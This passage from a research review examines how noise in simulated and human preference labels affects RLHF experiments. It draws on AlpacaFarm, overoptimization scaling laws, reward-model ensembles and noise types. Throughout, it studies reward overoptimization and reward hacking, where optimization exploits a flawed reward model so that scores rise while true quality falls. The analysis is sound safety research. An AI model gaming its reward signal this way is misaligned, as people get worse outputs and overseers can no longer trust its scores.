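Dubois and colleagues' main test was whether simulation ranks methods as people do. They measured this with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical:

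ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / [m(m² − 1)]

where m is the number of systems. The correlation was 0.98 across what the paper describes as eleven systems. Its table gives both win rates for only ten, but these also produce 0.98.

The simulator ranked only two neighbouring pairs of models in the wrong order. It ranked the SFT model trained on 52,000 examples above the one trained on 10,000, by 39.2% to 36.7%, while people ranked the 10,000-example model higher, by 44.3% to 40.7%. It also put ChatGPT far ahead of PPO, by 61.4% to 46.8%, while people put PPO slightly ahead, by 55.1% to 52.9%.

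Dubois and colleagues don't consider either mismatch a major mistake. That seems right for the two SFT models, whose differences are small compared with the standard error of about 1.7 points on each win rate. The other mismatch is larger than a swap of adjacent ranks suggests, because the two judges differ by almost 17 points on the gap between ChatGPT and PPO. But the human result is partly an artifact of the setup, because ChatGPT was told to keep its answers under 1,000 characters and both kinds of annotator prefer longer ones.

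Four of the ten systems came from OpenAI or Meta and were not trained on AlpacaFarm's labels. Their human-judged win rates against the reference model range from 6.5% for LLaMA 7B to 69.8% for GPT-4, and almost any sensible judge would rank those two correctly. Without these four systems, the correlation falls to 0.94.

That figure comes from only six models, and the only error is the swap between the two SFT models. Just 6 of the 720 possible orders of six models would give a correlation of 0.94 or higher, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. But six models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.99.

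The two SFT models didn't learn from preference labels either, so only four methods test whether simulated labels can replace human ones in training. These four ranked in the same order with simulated annotators as with human ones, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

The four methods' gains over the SFT model trained on 10,000 examples give more detail than their ranks. One of the methods, binary FeedME, continues supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer from each pair.

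| Method | Gain in simulation (points) | Gain with people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-1,024 | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Binary FeedME | −0.1 | −6.4 |

Simulation predicted the benefit of PPO very well. It was too optimistic about the other three methods, especially binary FeedME, which had no effect in simulation but produced answers that people judged clearly worse. Each gain has a standard error of roughly 2.4 points, so some of these differences are probably noise. DPO tied with PPO at 46.8% in simulation and would have been a useful fifth case, but the paper reports no human win rate for it.

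A ranking can also correlate highly with the human one and still get the most important comparison wrong. Suppose the single GPT-4 prompt had ranked all six models as the pool did, except that it put best-of-1,024 above PPO. Its correlation with the human ranking would still have been 0.89, but anyone relying on it would have picked the wrong method.

Dubois and colleagues don't report the same correlation for models trained on labels from the single prompt. The ranking test therefore supports using the noisy pool as a simulator, but it doesn't show how much of the pool's success depends on the added variability.

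### Settings that did not transfer

Simulated annotators can rank methods correctly even when the methods' settings don't carry over to human labels. PPO's penalty coefficient, for example, was ten times higher for human labels (0.02) than for simulated ones (0.002).

If PPO makes an answer 1,000 times as likely as it was under the SFT model, the penalty is based on the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is 6.9. This comes to 0.14 points of reward with the human setting and 0.014 with the simulated one. Someone who used the simulated setting in an experiment with people would barely restrain the model from moving away from the SFT model.

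This may matter less if the researcher stops training early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a stronger penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping sooner, though they warn that the result could depend heavily on other settings. In AlpacaFarm the best stopping point was similar for both kinds of labels, so it may be safer to use simulation to choose the stopping point than to choose the penalty.

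### A realistic simulator trains a worse model

Noise that helps a simulation predict human experiments can also spoil the model it trains. Dubois and colleagues took PPO models trained on each kind of label and had people judge all of them:

| Model | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| PPO, human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16, human labels | 51% |
| PPO, single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| SFT model, before RLHF | 44% |
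| PPO, noisy pool | 43% |

People judged the model no better after PPO on the noisy pool than before. PPO with the single GPT-4 prompt improved it by six points, even though that prompt simulated human annotators less well. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance, and recommend a consistent annotator for anyone who wants to release a model trained on simulated labels.

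Simulated annotators reported a ten-point gain in win rate from PPO on the noisy pool. People saw no gain in a model trained this way, but they saw a gain of almost eleven points when PPO was trained on human labels. The simulated win rate therefore closely predicted the gain from training on human labels, but overstated the gain people saw from training on simulated ones.

Noise can't fully explain the differences in the table. Human labels vary much more than GPT-4's, yet the model trained on them was the best, five points ahead of the one trained on GPT-4's labels. This is probably because the human labels reflected what the human judges wanted, which mattered more than consistency. The pool's preferences may also have differed from people's in ways that PPO magnified.

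Training PPO on the pool without label flips, and having people judge the model's outputs, would show how much of the pool's poor result came from noise. The paper doesn't include such a model. The PPO runs it compares also stopped at different points, after 40 steps for the noisy pool and 30 for GPT-4.

### Experiments with a known reward

When people judge answers, nobody knows an answer's true quality, and measuring it even roughly takes many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this problem by using a large reward model in place of people and treating its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. The gold model had six billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then optimize against a small model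 and check the gold reward at every stage.

Their labels had no noise at all, since the answer with the higher gold reward always won. Overoptimization appeared anyway. For best-of-n sampling, the change in gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized model and the original one. For best-of-n sampling, that divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how quickly the reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly errors reduce it. This β is unrelated to PPO's penalty coefficient. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and confirmed it up to 60,000.

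The gold reward peaks at d = α / (2β), where the gain is α² / (4β). These made-up values, all with α = 1, show how far a modest change in β can move the peak:

| β | n at the peak | Gain at the peak | Gain at n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | about 6,100 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.25 | about 150 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.35 | about 20 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

A researcher who stops at n = 1,024 would see no overoptimization in the first row and severe overoptimization in the third. This may best explain the AlpacaFarm result. Clean labels probably don't prevent overoptimization, but they can push the peak beyond the range a researcher tests.

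With more labels, the gold reward peaked higher and fell less afterwards. With fewer than about 2,000, the small reward models did little better than chance. By the earlier estimate, AlpacaFarm's 10,000 noisy labels are equivalent to about 2,500 unflipped labels from the pool, not far above that threshold. The threshold may well differ for AlpacaFarm's larger reward model, but flipping labels and collecting too few should do similar kinds of damage.

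Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that human annotators may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, which gives optimization a second way to go wrong. The gold reward model in their setup can't substitute for people in this important respect, because it both provides the labels and defines which answers are truly better.

### Noise can change which remedy looks safe

Coste and colleagues used the same design to ask whether several reward models together resist overoptimization better than one. They trained five on the same labels and combined the scores in three ways:

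Mean: average of the five scores

Worst case: lowest of the five scores

Uncertainty-weighted: average − λ × variance of the five scores

Suppose four reward models give an answer 2 points and the fifth overrates it at 7, while all five give another answer 2.5. The overrated answer ranks higher by mean score, 3 to 2.5, but the other answer ranks higher by worst-case score, 2.5 to 2. The other answer also ranks higher under uncertainty weighting, which subtracts λ times the variance from the mean. With λ = 0.5, it wins by 2.5 to 1, because the overrated answer's scores have a variance of 4 and the other's have none.

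Coste and colleagues ran their experiments with 0% and 25% of labels flipped, and repeated some with 35%. In best-of-n sampling, up to n = 12,500, none of the three ways of combining reward models led to overoptimization on clean labels. With 25% of labels flipped, averaging led to overoptimization, but the two more cautious methods did not. Testing only on clean labels would have made simple averaging look sufficient.

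The work of Coste and colleagues is probably the clearest example outside AlpacaFarm of label noise changing a practical conclusion. Like Dubois and colleagues, they found overoptimization hard to see in best-of-n sampling without noise. They flipped 25% of the labels to make it visible when comparing reward models of different sizes.

The five reward models' scores help explain why averaging failed. During PPO on noisy labels, the variance between these scores started much higher than on clean labels. It then grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when PPO maximized the mean, but rose only about 20% with uncertainty weighting. Maximizing the mean seems to have led the model towards answers that one or two reward models overrated.

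Noise also made the ensembles look more valuable, but how much more depends on the metric. They improved the final gold reward in best-of-n sampling by around 30% on clean labels and up to 75% on noisy ones. Noise had lowered the baseline reward, however, which makes the same absolute gain a larger percentage. Measured as a win rate against a single reward model, uncertainty weighting scored practically the same on clean labels (57.2%) and noisy ones (58.2%).

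PPO needed a penalty in either case. With a small penalty of 0.01, the two cautious ways of combining reward models prevented overoptimization without losing much performance. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance. The ensembles still outperformed single models at 35% noise.

These conclusions depend on the label flips being independent. If the annotators all prefer confident but wrong answers, the five reward models will probably all learn that preference, and none of the three ways of combining their scores can detect an error that all five share.

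### The rate of noise and the type of noise

Noise has a smaller effect on the quality of the final model. Gao, Alon and Metzler tested this for DPO on summaries of Reddit posts and helpful dialogue replies. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter language model and used an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. For each prompt, the smaller model wrote eight answers, which they grouped into four pairs.

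They then added one of three kinds of noise: uniform flips (random noise), errors from the Bradley–Terry choice rule (stochastic noise), or a separate normally distributed error in each answer's gold reward (Gaussian noise). They adjusted each kind to produce the same share of wrong labels, from 5% to 50%, and repeated each experiment with five to ten random seeds.

The three kinds of noise were about equally harmful at any given error rate. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate over the SFT model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model with 45% of labels wrong, and made it worse only at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

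Because of this steepening, the amount of simulated noise matters more at high rates. Under the simple model with equally hard pairs, AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers depart from the common answer 27% of the time, while the noisy pool departs from its own favourite 35% of the time. Both rates lie below the steepest part of the curve. An eight-point error would distort an experiment much more if it started at 40%.

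The finding about noise types supports using uniform flips only if the researcher doesn't clean the data. Gao, Alon and Metzler also discarded pairs whose gold rewards were too close to give a clear winner. A fairly strict threshold removed more than half of the pairs, yet performance improved consistently under stochastic and Gaussian noise, since most of the wrong labels were on close pairs. Filtering didn't help under random noise, where flips are uniform, because the remaining pairs had the same proportion of wrong labels.

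A simulation with uniform flips would therefore lead researchers to reject a remedy that might work with people, whose mistakes probably cluster on close pairs. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because the filter used the gold reward, which real projects don't have. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the SFT model, another response to noise, generally did not help with any of the three.

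None of the three kinds of noise can represent a bias that annotators share, such as a preference for length. The experiment also measured DPO models only at the end of training, so it can't show whether noise changes when they start to get worse.

### Have newer experiments repeated the result?

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that repeats AlpacaFarm's full comparison with current models. Such an experiment would train models on human labels and on simulated labels with different amounts of variability, then have people judge the models at several stages of optimization. Several newer experiments cover parts of this comparison.

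The most substantial study found is by Aouad and colleagues, who in September 2026 used the 70-billion-parameter reward model Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold standard. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its labels. For the noisy version, they drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They then sampled up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 test prompts.

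For each reward model, Aouad and colleagues found the value of n with the highest gold reward and checked how this peak grew with the number of labels. The scaling law described earlier explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest model on clean labels and 95.1% on noisy ones. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%. They suspect that noisy labels follow the formula closely only once there are enough of them for the errors to average out.

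Noise left the general shape of this relationship intact, which is encouraging for researchers who want to study such laws in simulation. But the experiment is about the height of the peak, while AlpacaFarm's disputed result is about what happens after it. The experiment also used no human labels, and Aouad and colleagues list a test with human preferences as future work.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a human evaluation in which people judged an ordinary PPO model to be better after 79 steps than at the start, but much worse by step 158, even though its reward model's score kept rising. AlpacaFarm also found that human win rates can fall while the score climbs.

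In a separate experiment, the same study added moderate label noise (15%) to the training data of its 1.1-billion-parameter reward models. Every algorithm's gold reward fell, but the study's own method, BSPO, still scored highest, much as AlpacaFarm's ranking test would suggest.

Uniform flips are still common in simulations of human annotators. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls flipping a fixed share of preference pairs "a standard protocol" and uses it to represent human labels that are noisy, subjective or contradictory. The same random flips therefore represent both carelessness and real differences of opinion.

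Estimates of the right noise rate also differ. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy human labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data at 39%, while *RLTHF* treated 25% as suspect. In Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiments, 25% noise did fairly little harm, but 39% was close to the point where performance began to drop steeply. A researcher could therefore reach quite different conclusions about how well a method copes with human labels, depending on which published figure for the same dataset they used.
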